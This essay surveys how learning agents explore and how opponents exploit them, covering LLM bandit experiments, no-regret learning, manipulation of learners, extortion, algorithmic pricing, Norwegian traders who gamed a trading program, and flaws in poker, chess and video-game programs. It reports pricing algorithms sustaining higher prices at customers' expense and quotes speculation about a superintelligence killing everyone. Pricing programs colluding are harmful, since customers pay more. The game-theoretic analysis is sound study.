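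In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested it with buttons like those above. In their main problem, one of five buttons paid 60% of the time and the other four paid 40%. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a description of the problem and the history of results, then asked which button to press next. They varied the prompt in five ways, for example by hinting that the model should explore or letting it reason step by step before answering.

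With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on in more than 60% of the 500-round runs and never went back to it. An agent that always presses the button with the better average so far can get stuck in the same way. A run that gets stuck on a 40% button loses about 100 points over 500 rounds. In other set-ups, the models kept pressing all the buttons about equally often instead of settling on the better ones.

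The only set-up that worked used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, replaced the raw history with a summary of each button's average and number of presses, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 then explored well and earned about as much as Thompson sampling, but the same set-up failed without the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that a summary is easy to write for five buttons but may be hard to write for a more complicated task. They could afford only a few runs of each set-up with GPT-4 (20 for the basic prompt over 500 rounds and 40 for the successful one over 200), so the exact failure rates are uncertain.

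*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) reports better results on a different kind of problem. After each round, the model usually learned what every option would have earned, so it didn't need to explore, but the payoffs could change over time, even in ways designed to hurt it. A learner is "no-regret" if its regret always grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grew as the square root of $T$, it would be 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

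The models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most of the problems, including repeated games against each other. But Park and colleagues found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed. They then designed a training method that penalises regret directly, without labels for the right actions, and it helped in those cases. They don't claim to show whether language models in general are no-regret learners.

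Both studies tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, and current models are far more capable. A current model that can run code could presumably write a short Thompson sampling program and use it to choose the buttons. Neither study addressed the harder question of how well models explore in tasks where no standard method applies, such as running a business.

### Does learning always require failure?

In an online discussion, one writer argued that even a superintelligence would keep making mistakes, because nobody can learn to do something without failing at it. The writer distinguished knowing facts about the world from knowing how to act in it, and added that even the facts mostly come from people trying things and writing down what happened. No such record exists for something radically new, so a superintelligence that attempted it would have to learn from its own failures, as humans do.

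One commenter replied that knowledge reduces the number of failures needed. Schools and books are valuable because they let people learn from others' failures, and existing records may contain enough information to work out how to do many things that nobody has tried. The two-button example partly supports this. Suppose the agent knows from the start that one button pays 60% and the other 50%, but not which is which. If it always presses the one that is more likely to be better, it makes only about 50 wrong choices on average, even if it goes on forever. But its knowledge has to be right, and Fan and Glynn's results suggest that an agent can do very badly if its assumptions are even slightly wrong.

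Another commenter expected mistakes to disappear almost completely above some level of intelligence, because an AI could practise in simulations. It could model atoms to simulate molecules, then use what it learned to simulate cells, people and eventually the whole world. Such a simulation might need little data, because it would consist of millions of identical parts that follow the same rules. The commenter made an exception for AI systems smarter than the one running the simulation, since simulating one would amount to building it.

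This is speculative. Simulation can reduce the harm from failures, and Cohen and colleagues list it among existing approaches to safe exploration, with driving as an example. But a simulation can be wrong where nobody has collected data, which is where a radically new project is most likely to need it.

Another objection was that the mistakes might not matter. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, but errors of that kind wouldn't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. The writer largely agreed, didn't expect humans to recognise a superintelligence's errors, and thought it could kill everyone if it wanted to. But the writer feared that it might also do so by accident, for example by getting some very advanced physics wrong. If so, a superintelligence could make disastrous mistakes that humans couldn't exploit because they couldn't predict them.

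## Can an opponent profit from knowing how an agent learns?

An opponent who knows how an agent learns may be able to teach it bad habits. Game theorists study this in repeated games, where two players face the same choice round after round. One player, the learner, follows a learning algorithm. The other knows the algorithm and plans ahead, and may accept losses now to change what the learner does later.

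### Predicting the next move

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is one of the standard algorithms for learning in repeated games. After each round, the learner works out what each of its actions would have earned against the opponent's move and adds this to a running total for that action. It then picks its next action at random, favouring the actions with high totals. In the version that Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, study, the probability of playing action $b$ in round $t$ is

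$$y(b,t)=\frac{e^{\eta\, r(b,t)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{\eta\, r(b',t)}},$$

where $r(b,t)$ is the running total for $b$ when round $t$ begins. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets how strongly the learner reacts to the totals.

The totals depend only on the opponent's past moves. An opponent who knows the game and the learning rate can therefore calculate exactly how likely the learner is to choose each move next, but can't predict the random draw itself.

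Suppose the learner plays rock-paper-scissors with a learning rate of 0.1. It starts by playing each move with probability one third, and the opponent plays rock. The totals become 1 for paper, 0 for rock and −1 for scissors, so the learner's next move is paper with probability 36.7%, rock with 33.2% and scissors with 30.1%. The opponent plays scissors and gains 0.035 points on average. Now rock has the highest total and scissors the lowest, so the opponent plays paper and gains 0.067 on average. All three totals are then back at zero, and the opponent can repeat the cycle.

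The opponent earns about 0.1 points every three rounds by repeating rock, scissors, paper forever. Multiplicative weights uses only each move's total payoff, so it never detects the order of the moves.

The opponent's profit shrinks as the learning rate falls, and designers usually choose a lower rate for a longer game. At a rate of 0.003, which is typical for a game of a million rounds, the opponent earns only about 0.001 points a round from the same cycle, or 1,000 points in total.

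In *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Guo and Mu (2023) work out the opponent's best sequence of moves against a learner that uses Hedge, in zero-sum games where each player has two actions. The number of possible sequences doubles with every round, but they prove that the best one repeats in a cycle, except for a relatively small number of rounds at the end. Suppose the opponent wins 1 point from the learner if both choose left, 2 points if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. The cycle is then two rounds of left and one of right. An unexploitable player would use the same proportions but in a random order, so the opponent's extra profit comes from the timing of its moves.

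In a zero-sum game, the learner's regret limits how much an opponent can gain by exploiting how it learns. A learner with almost no regret has done about as well as if it had always played the single best reply to the opponent's overall mix of moves. That reply earns at least the value of the game, so if the learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero, the opponent's extra profit per round must shrink too. Most dealings between buyers and sellers, or employers and workers, aren't zero-sum, and there the learner doesn't have this protection.

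### Training the learner and then cashing in

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, describe a small game in which manipulation pays far more. The opponent chooses top or bottom while the learner chooses left, middle or right. Each cell of the table gives the opponent's points first and the learner's second. (The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.)

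| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent scores only when it plays bottom while the learner plays right. But if the opponent always plays bottom, the learner soon discovers that middle is its best reply, and the opponent loses 2 points a round.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the learner always picks the action with the highest running total. The opponent plays top for the first 500 rounds. The learner settles on left, which earns it 0.1 points a round and the opponent nothing. By round 500, the totals are 50 for left, 0 for right and −500 for middle.

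Then the opponent switches to bottom for the rest of the game. Left now loses the learner a point a round, so left's total falls to 0 after 50 rounds and the learner changes to right. Middle would be a better reply, but its total is still −450 at that point and rises by only one point a round, so it doesn't catch up until the game is over. The opponent collects 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, 900 points in all.

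The learner earns 50 points in the first phase, loses them before it switches to right, and finishes with 0. Playing left throughout would have earned −450, and playing middle or right throughout would have earned 0. The learner therefore has no regret, even though the opponent has been steering it from the first round. Its mistake appears only when the rounds in which it played right are examined separately. Playing middle in those rounds would have earned it 450 more points. This is its swap regret, which is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each action it played with some other action.

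Always choosing the action with the highest total isn't a no-regret method in general, but the opponent's plan also works against multiplicative weights if the game is long enough. Over a million rounds with a learning rate of 0.003, the opponent would earn about 894,000 points on average. The learner's regret would be less than 150 points, while its swap regret would be close to 450,000.

Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works against any "mean-based" algorithm, meaning one that hardly ever picks an action whose total payoff has fallen well behind another's. Several popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including EXP3, which, like the agent with the two buttons, learns only the payoff of the action it chose.

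Instead of training the learner, the opponent could openly commit to one strategy and let the learner best-respond to it. The most it can earn this way, called its Stackelberg value, is 0. If it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the opponent loses 2 points. If it plays bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whatever the learner does. Training the learner first raises the opponent's average from 0 to 0.9 points a round, and replacing the 0.1 in the table with a smaller number would bring it closer to 1.

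### Which learners are safe?

Deng and colleagues also prove that an opponent can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no action that it could replace with others without ever lowering its payoff. The opponent plays the same random mix of actions every round, adjusted slightly in advance so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. A no-regret learner will then choose other replies in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The Stackelberg value is never lower than what the opponent would get in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and it is often higher, so the opponent can gain just from knowing that the other player will adapt.

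This guarantee can fail if there is more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn a point whenever their choices match. A third player has no choice and earns a point only if both learners choose their second option. If both learners start with the first option and stay with it, neither has any regret, and the third player earns nothing even though its Stackelberg value is 1.

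An opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round only in some games and against some learners. Deng and colleagues prove that it can't do so in zero-sum games, against a no-regret learner with only two actions, or against a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The proof for swap regret groups the rounds by the learner's action. Low swap regret means that, within each group, the learner's action was nearly as good as the best reply to the opponent's average play. The opponent could therefore have earned only slightly more in those rounds than by committing to that average mix, which would earn at most the Stackelberg value. The trained learner in the example doesn't have low swap regret because the opponent played bottom every time the learner played right, and right isn't the best reply to bottom.

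Low-regret learners with two actions are safe because they also have low swap regret. Such a learner could have replaced its second action with its first, replaced its first with its second, or exchanged the two throughout. Low regret means that the gain from each of the first two changes is small. The gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of those two gains, so it must also be small.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, so a designer who expects this kind of manipulation can prevent it. However, the opponent can still collect its Stackelberg value, which may leave the learner with a low payoff, and the theorems bound only average profits over a long game.

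### When it pays to be manipulable

A learner usually doesn't know what its opponent wants. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) ask which algorithm the learner should use in that case. In their model, the learner commits to an algorithm, and the opponent studies it and chooses the most profitable plan against it. A market designer or large company that has to publish its algorithms might be in the learner's position.

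One learning algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it earns the learner at least about as much against every opponent and much more against at least one. In some games, multiplicative weights is dominated, so the learner could switch to the algorithm that dominates it without any lasting disadvantage. Algorithms with low swap regret are never dominated.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues reach these results by treating an algorithm as a menu of every long-run pattern of play that an opponent could bring about. The opponent picks the pattern it likes best. In the example above, the menu for multiplicative weights includes playing top against left for about half the game and bottom against right for the other half. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, even though they work in very different ways. The menu of every other no-regret algorithm includes all the patterns on this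 shared menu.

Adding an item to the menu can benefit both sides, so the shortest menu is not always best for the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work on contracts in which the learner and the opponent both earn more if the learner uses an algorithm that the opponent can manipulate. In auctions, by contrast, a seller facing a bidder that uses a mean-based algorithm can design a changing series of auctions that captures the goods' full value to the bidder. There are infinitely many undominated algorithms, and the best choice depends on which opponents the learner expects to face.

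### How hard is it to find the best manipulation?

In the three-action game, the opponent's plan had only two steps. With dozens of actions, the best plan might involve teaching the learner a long series of habits, each preparing for the next. Deng and colleagues describe this as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on its running totals, so the opponent has to steer those totals along the most profitable path. They left open how to find that path.

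Assos and colleagues proved in 2025 that, unless P = NP, any fast method for planning against multiplicative weights will in some games fall short of the best possible plan by at least a fixed amount per round. P = NP would mean that a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses games in which a nearly perfect plan would also give a nearly perfect answer to a version of the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home, and each leg has length 1 or 2.

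*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to a broad class of mean-based algorithms and shows that the problem remains hard if the opponent may randomise its moves. The problem is much easier in zero-sum games. If the opponent makes the best reply to the learner's current probabilities every round, its total payoff falls short of the best possible plan's by at most the learner's regret. However, the opponent has little to gain from manipulation in those games.

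A learner shouldn't rely on this difficulty for protection. The theorems concern specially constructed games in which the number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. They only rule out quickly finding a nearly optimal plan, and an opponent can make a large profit with a plan that is far from optimal. Assos and colleagues build on a result showing that it is hard to get within about 0.1% of the best travelling salesman tour, so the resulting shortfall in the opponent's profit may be tiny. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis start from a problem with a much wider gap, which may make the unavoidable shortfall larger in their games. Researchers have fast methods for many practical cases, including certain auctions and contracts, games with two actions per player, and learners with short memories.

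### Extorting a player who adapts

The opponents so far have profited from a learner's memory of past payoffs. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can also profit if the other side adjusts its whole strategy to raise its own score. They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

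Suppose one player, the extortioner, uses the following rule. The last column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next, with 1 subtracted if it has just cooperated.

| What happened last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 |
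| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

These changes must average zero over a long game, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Each change also equals

$$\tfrac{1}{26}\big[(s_X-1)-3(s_Y-1)\big],$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the points that the extortioner and the other player got in that round. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the bracket is $2-3\times2=-4$. Since the average change is zero, the extortioner's average score above 1 must be three times the other player's, whatever the other player does.

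The other player's best response is to cooperate every time, which earns it an average of 1.91 points a round and the extortioner 3.73. If the other player always defects, both soon get 1 point a round. A player that tries different policies and keeps whatever raises its own score will therefore tend to drift towards full cooperation, and most of the benefit will go to the extortioner.

A learner that uses multiplicative weights would instead end up defecting almost all the time, so the extortioner would get only about 1 point a round. The learner calculates what defecting would have earned against the moves the extortioner actually made, and defecting always looks better because it earns 5 instead of 3 when the extortioner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 when the extortioner defects. As Assos and colleagues point out, regret doesn't account for how an opponent might have reacted to a different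 action. In this game, that omission prevents extortion, but the learner also earns 0.91 points a round less than it could have by giving in.

Extortion also fails against someone who recognises it and refuses to give in. Defecting every time lowers that player's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If both players use the extortioner's rule, each ends up with 1 point a round. The strategy therefore works best if only one side adapts.

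### Programs that set prices

Sellers' pricing programs also play repeated games, mostly against each other. Economists often simulate them with Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every result. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes simulations in which competing Q-learning programs set prices higher than ordinary competition would produce, although this depended on the algorithm's details.

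A seller can benefit when its pricing program is predictable. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the program punishes a rival that departs from the high price. A rival that expects this has less reason to undercut, so both sellers can profit at their customers' expense.

It isn't clear how often real sellers use such programs. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites evidence that some companies do, while *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread. Q-learning is too slow to be practical to train from scratch in a live market, so a company that used it would probably train the program beforehand.

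### The traders who moved a robot's prices

Two Norwegian day traders made money from a trading program's predictable reactions in 2007 and 2008. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They didn't know each other, but each noticed the same weakness in a program run by Timber Hill, part of the American firm Interactive Brokers. The program offered to buy and sell certain rarely traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange throughout the day, and earned the difference between its buying and selling prices.

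The program's prices depended on recent trades in a way that outsiders could work out, although it wasn't a learning algorithm in the sense of the theorems. According to Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), it raised both prices whenever someone bought from it and lowered both whenever someone sold to it, even if the trade was for only a small part of the shares on offer. Information Age reports that Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper the system was "fairly obvious" after a few trades.

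To illustrate the scheme with invented numbers, suppose the program offers to buy up to 1,000 shares at 99 kroner and sell up to 1,000 at 101, and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade.

1. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 101. The program's prices rise to 100 and 102.
2. He makes five purchases of 10 shares each, at 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106. The program is now willing to buy at 105.
3. He sells 1,000 shares back at 105. The program's buying price drops to 104, and he sells the remaining 50 shares at that price.

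The 50 extra shares cost 5,200 kroner and bring in the same amount, so moving the price costs the trader nothing. He makes 4 kroner on each of the first 1,000 shares, or 4,000 kroner. If the program had changed its prices only after someone took the full 1,000 shares, he would have had to buy 6,000 shares to push the price as far. Selling them back in the same way would have lost him 6,000 kroner.

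The real traders also used the scheme in reverse, selling first and pushing the price down. They usually had to finish within a few minutes, before anyone else traded in the same share, and sometimes they lost money. The charges covered 42 occasions for one man and 30 for the other, between November 2007 and March 2008. Before brokerage fees, the first man made 243,000 kroner and the second made 156,442.

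Their trades repeatedly set off the exchange's automatic alarms. On 14 March 2008, the price of one of the shares swung so much that the exchange halted trading in it. On 12 October 2010, Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to hand over 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them on 18 October 2011, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecution's appeal on 2 May 2012.

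The prosecutor's slides, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen 2012), record that all five judges in the Supreme Court case agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but three voted to acquit under an unwritten exception for conduct that the law wasn't meant to punish. The majority noted that the men had traded openly, that expert witnesses considered the practice generally accepted, and that such small traders could do little harm to the market.

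The majority also observed that a company may have good commercial reasons to use a program it knows others can exploit, because a better program might cost more than the losses it prevents. Timber Hill had been changing its prices after every trade, regardless of the trade's size. It stopped doing this, which removed the weakness the two men had used.

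## Have people been able to use the flaws of the strongest poker, chess and video-game programs?

The two Norwegian traders made about 400,000 kroner by exploiting a fairly simple program. Game programs face harder tests, because every opponent is trying to beat them. In some games, researchers can also measure how far a program is from perfect play and compare that gap with what people have won from it.

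### Measuring a flaw in poker

Most of this work concerns two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table over four rounds of betting. Before the deal, one player must bet a fixed amount called the big blind and the other must bet half as much. They swap these roles after every hand. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who always folds alternates between losing a full big blind and losing half of one, which averages 750 mbb per hand.

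A poker program's exploitability is what the best possible opponent would win from it, averaged over the two roles. This opponent can't see the program's cards but knows how it plays every hand it might hold, and so can work out from its bets what it probably has. Suppose that in the last round the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. It always bets with a strong hand and bets half the time with a weak one, so one bet in three is a bluff. If the pot then contains 4 big blinds and calling costs 1, an opponent whose hand beats only the bluffs earns an average of

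$$\tfrac13\times 4-\tfrac23\times 1=\tfrac23$$

of a big blind by calling. If the program bluffed with only a quarter of its weak hands, one bet in five would be a bluff and calling would earn nothing. If it bluffed even less, the opponent could safely fold, and the program's strong hands would win less than they should.

The full calculation does this for every hand and every sequence of bets, working backwards from the end. Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, has about $3.19\times10^{14}$ decision points. Researchers long thought the calculation was impossible for a game of this size, until a much faster method appeared in 2011.

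### A flaw too small to notice in a lifetime

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that they had practically solved the limit game. Their program, Cepheus, learned by self-play. At each decision point it tracked its regret for not having chosen each action and favoured the actions with the most regret. If both sides' regret per hand shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches a policy that no opponent can beat. Cepheus also reset negative regrets to zero, which let an action that had done badly return as soon as it proved useful. The calculation took 68.5 days on 200 computers.

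Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. To judge whether this matters, Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who always makes the best reply and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The player would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck would typically move the total by about 39,000. The player would therefore have more than a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

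Real opponents did much worse. In the two years after the announcement, visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus, which won an average of 170 mbb a hand, according to an extended version of the paper (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). Many of these visitors were probably weak players, and most never finished a match of 100 hands. The researchers therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and used half of each player's hands to rank the players and the other half to measure their results. Over 2,000 hands, roughly the average for this group, luck typically shifts a player's result by about 100 mbb a hand, so without the split the top group would have consisted largely of lucky players. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb a hand, and the bottom fifth lost 225.

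### Large flaws that cost little

Cepheus's predecessors had much larger flaws. The table shows how many mbb per hand the best possible opponent would win from some of them, and how many Cepheus won. The University of Alberta built Polaris for matches against professionals and Hyperborean for competitions between programs.

| Program | Lost to the best possible opponent | Lost to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
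| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 mbb a hand from a weaker player. The 2008 version of Polaris could have lost almost five times that much per hand, but it narrowly won its match against professionals. The 2007 version had narrowly lost.

An opponent who already knew the best reply to Polaris 2008 would need to play about 1,800 hands, or nine hours, before their profit was two standard errors above zero. Cepheus would need about 200,000 hands to reach the same point against Polaris. It plays nearly perfectly but doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it profits only when the opponent makes mistakes that lose to sound play. The professionals could adapt, but they had to discover Polaris's weaknesses from the cards they happened to see.

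Hyperborean 2009 was far more exploitable than the 2008 programs but lost less to Cepheus, so a series of matches would have made it look like an improvement. Its developers had split a simplified version of the game into fragments and solved each separately, which allowed finer detail but removed any guarantee that the fragments fitted together.

### Losing more than a player who always folds

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the game has around $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for a program to calculate a policy for each. Developers therefore used to solve a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program responded as if the bet had been a similar size from the smaller game.

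Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how much no-limit poker programs could lose. The game is too large to compute the best reply, so they used a simple search. The search first treats all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards as equally likely, except those that include a card it can see. After each of the program's actions, it looks up how likely the program was to act that way with each pair and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again after the program's response. The search plays legal poker, so its average winnings can't exceed the program's true exploitability.

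The table gives the search's average winnings in mbb per hand. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the main competition for poker programs in 2016. In the last two columns, the search only checked or called in the first two rounds.

| Program | Search only folds or calls | It can also bet the pot or all its chips | It can use 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
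| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that treats every hand separately | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs lost more than four times as much as a player who always folds. Slumbot lost 522 mbb a hand even to an opponent that never raised. Yet these programs were strong by the usual standard. Slumbot, for example, had lost only about 12 mbb a hand to the winner of the 2016 competition. It had also beaten Act1, although the search won less from Act1 than from Slumbot.

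The program in the bottom row of the table treats every hand separately but accounts for only a few bet sizes. The search lost to it when restricted to those sizes, though a perfect opponent under the same restriction would have won 90 mbb a hand. When the search could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb a hand. The programs' losses therefore came from where developers had simplified the game. For the two Hyperborean programs, treating different hands as identical caused larger losses than leaving out bet sizes.

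The most profitable way to use a flaw can be hard to find even with full access to the program. When the search used all 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won only 619 mbb a hand from Hyperborean 2013, an eighth of what it won by waiting for the third round. It won less because it bet too much before it knew enough about the program's cards.

No human opponent could query the program this way. A person sees at most one of its hands at a time, and often none, because a player who folds doesn't reveal any cards.

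### Libratus and the nightly repairs

No program had beaten top human players at no-limit hold'em before January 2017. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, then played 120,000 hands in 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Its developers, Brown and Sandholm, report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand and beat each of the four individually. Carnegie Mellon's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the total margin as \$1,766,250 in chips, or about \$14.70 a hand with a big blind of \$100.

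The professionals had good reason to look for weaknesses, because \$120,000 of the \$200,000 they shared depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. They also studied and planned together throughout the match.

One possible weakness of Libratus was how it handled bet sizes. In the first two rounds of a hand, it mostly followed a policy that it had calculated in advance for a limited list of sizes, so it might respond to a \$101 bet as if it were \$100. This rounding does little harm, but the right response to \$150 is probably quite different from the right response to \$100 or \$200. In the later rounds, Libratus calculated a new response to the exact amount.

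Every night, Libratus checked which bet sizes the professionals had used most in the first betting round and how far these were from the sizes on its list. By morning, it had calculated responses to some of the missing sizes and added them to its policy. Sandholm said that it repaired the top three holes each night. The professionals' own bets thus determined which holes it repaired, and each repair then worked against every professional. As the match went on, they bet more aggressively early in each hand, apparently to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest.

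Libratus also varied its bet sizes between hands, which forced the players to keep adapting. It mostly did not try to exploit the players' mistakes, because doing so would have made it exploitable too.

Lisý and Bowling tested other programs, so their results don't apply to Libratus. Libratus didn't treat different hands as identical during actual play, which removes one of the main sources of the losses they found. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability only in small variants of poker, where they could compute it exactly. In one variant, exploitability was 1,465 mbb a hand for a program that rounded unfamiliar bets and 119 for one that calculated a new response, as Libratus did. In another, calculating later rounds on the assumption that the opponent had played as expected raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb a hand, while a safer method lowered it to 10.

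The match is good evidence that four skilled and motivated people couldn't profit from Libratus in 20 days. It is weaker evidence about a copy that never changes, because the professionals did find holes and could have used each of them against such a copy for the rest of the match.

### Chess programs that miss a forced win

In chess, nobody can measure a program's exploitability, because nobody knows what perfect play is from the starting position. Perfect play is known for positions with only a few pieces left, which researchers have analyzed exhaustively. The results are stored in tablebases, which record whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with ordinary chess engines, which play strong moves in any position but mostly without a guarantee that those moves are perfect.

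A tablebase lets researchers identify mistakes with certainty, such as a move that turns a win into a draw. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used three- and four-piece tablebases to count the errors of Leela Chess Zero, a leading program that learned chess by self-play. Leela has a neural network that suggests promising moves and a search that examines where they lead. Haque and colleagues tested both the network alone and the full program, in an intermediate and a strong version.

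The search usually corrects the network's errors. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position where the network favoured the wrong move, but the search found a forced checkmate after examining only 15 positions. In another, Leela hadn't found the winning sequence after examining more than a million positions, although a conventional engine would typically find it almost at once. Conventional engines check a much wider range of moves, whereas Leela spends little time on moves its network rates as unpromising.

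Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess problem with a forced checkmate, is an even harder test. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela missed the checkmate after examining 60 million positions. It spent 92.5% of its search on one wrong first move and only 7.4% on the right one, and estimated that the side with the forced checkmate had about a 6% chance of winning. Stockfish did better.

Someone who had memorised the solution could win from that position against any program, but they would first have to reach it from the starting position against an opponent that normally outplays them long before the endgame. Similarly, a person with a tablebase would know how to punish Leela's errors in positions with three or four pieces, but Leela has usually won by then. Humans generally can't beat the top engines on equal terms, even though these engines still make mistakes that researchers can prove.

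### Video games: simple tactics that kept working

People have had more success in video games. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its program for the team game Dota 2, which had just beaten the world champions. By OpenAI's count, the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games over four days. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Some of these teams may have found a tactic they could repeat, but better teams would also have won more often without one.

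AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won its first ten games against two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, then beat it in a live game in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, the program turned its army round to deal with them, which gave him time to build a stronger army. He beat a new version that had trained for only a week and had to move its view around the map as a human does, so the earlier versions may not have had the same flaw.

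Ding's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes work, first published in 2024, on agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter II. The agents learned from images of the screen and played against each other under five training methods. The most elaborate method, league training, includes agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agent.

Ding froze the best agents from each method and, for each one, trained another program solely to beat it. These opponents won between 88% and 100% of the time on average, and 94% against the agents from league training. People then played against the agents. The agents had learned some sensible habits, such as defending when a person attacked, but people could beat them "rather consistently" by staying in a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moment.

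Ding does not report the number of players or games. These agents are also much weaker at their game than Libratus or Leela are at theirs. The computer opponent that comes with Street Fighter beats most of them, though judging by their ratings, the best agents would beat it about two times in three. Their failures are therefore poor evidence about the strongest game programs.

A good record against fixed opponents can be misleading. In one test, an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponents completed the entire game more than 60% of the time, which Ding says is better than people with hours of practice. Another agent trained against a built-in opponent lost about 99% of the time to a program trained to beat it.

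### Finding a flaw by playing

The size of a flaw is a poor guide to whether people will find it. Before Cepheus, poker programs had flaws worth several times a professional's usual profit, but luck hides an edge of that size for hundreds or thousands of hands. In a fighting game, a player can see within minutes whether a tactic works. A player evenly matched with the program would win at least nine bouts out of ten only about 1% of the time, so ten bouts are enough to notice that something is wrong with the opponent.

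To exploit a flaw, a person must also be able to create the situation in which the program errs. Anyone can crouch and kick in Street Fighter, and Komincz could send units to AlphaStar's base whenever he liked. The professionals could choose unusual bet sizes against Libratus at any time, which may be why its developers concentrated the nightly repairs on its responses to those bets. But a chess player facing Leela can't reach the position in Plaskett's puzzle at will.

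Someone with a copy of a program can have a computer look for its flaws instead, as Lisý and Bowling did. A person could then use what the computer finds, but only if it is a plan they can remember. Lisý and Bowling's poker search would be very hard to imitate. It won most of its money with nothing more complicated than pot-sized bets, but to know when to make them, a person would have to track the probabilities of more than a thousand possible hands.

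## Do people profit from the mistakes of language-model agents?

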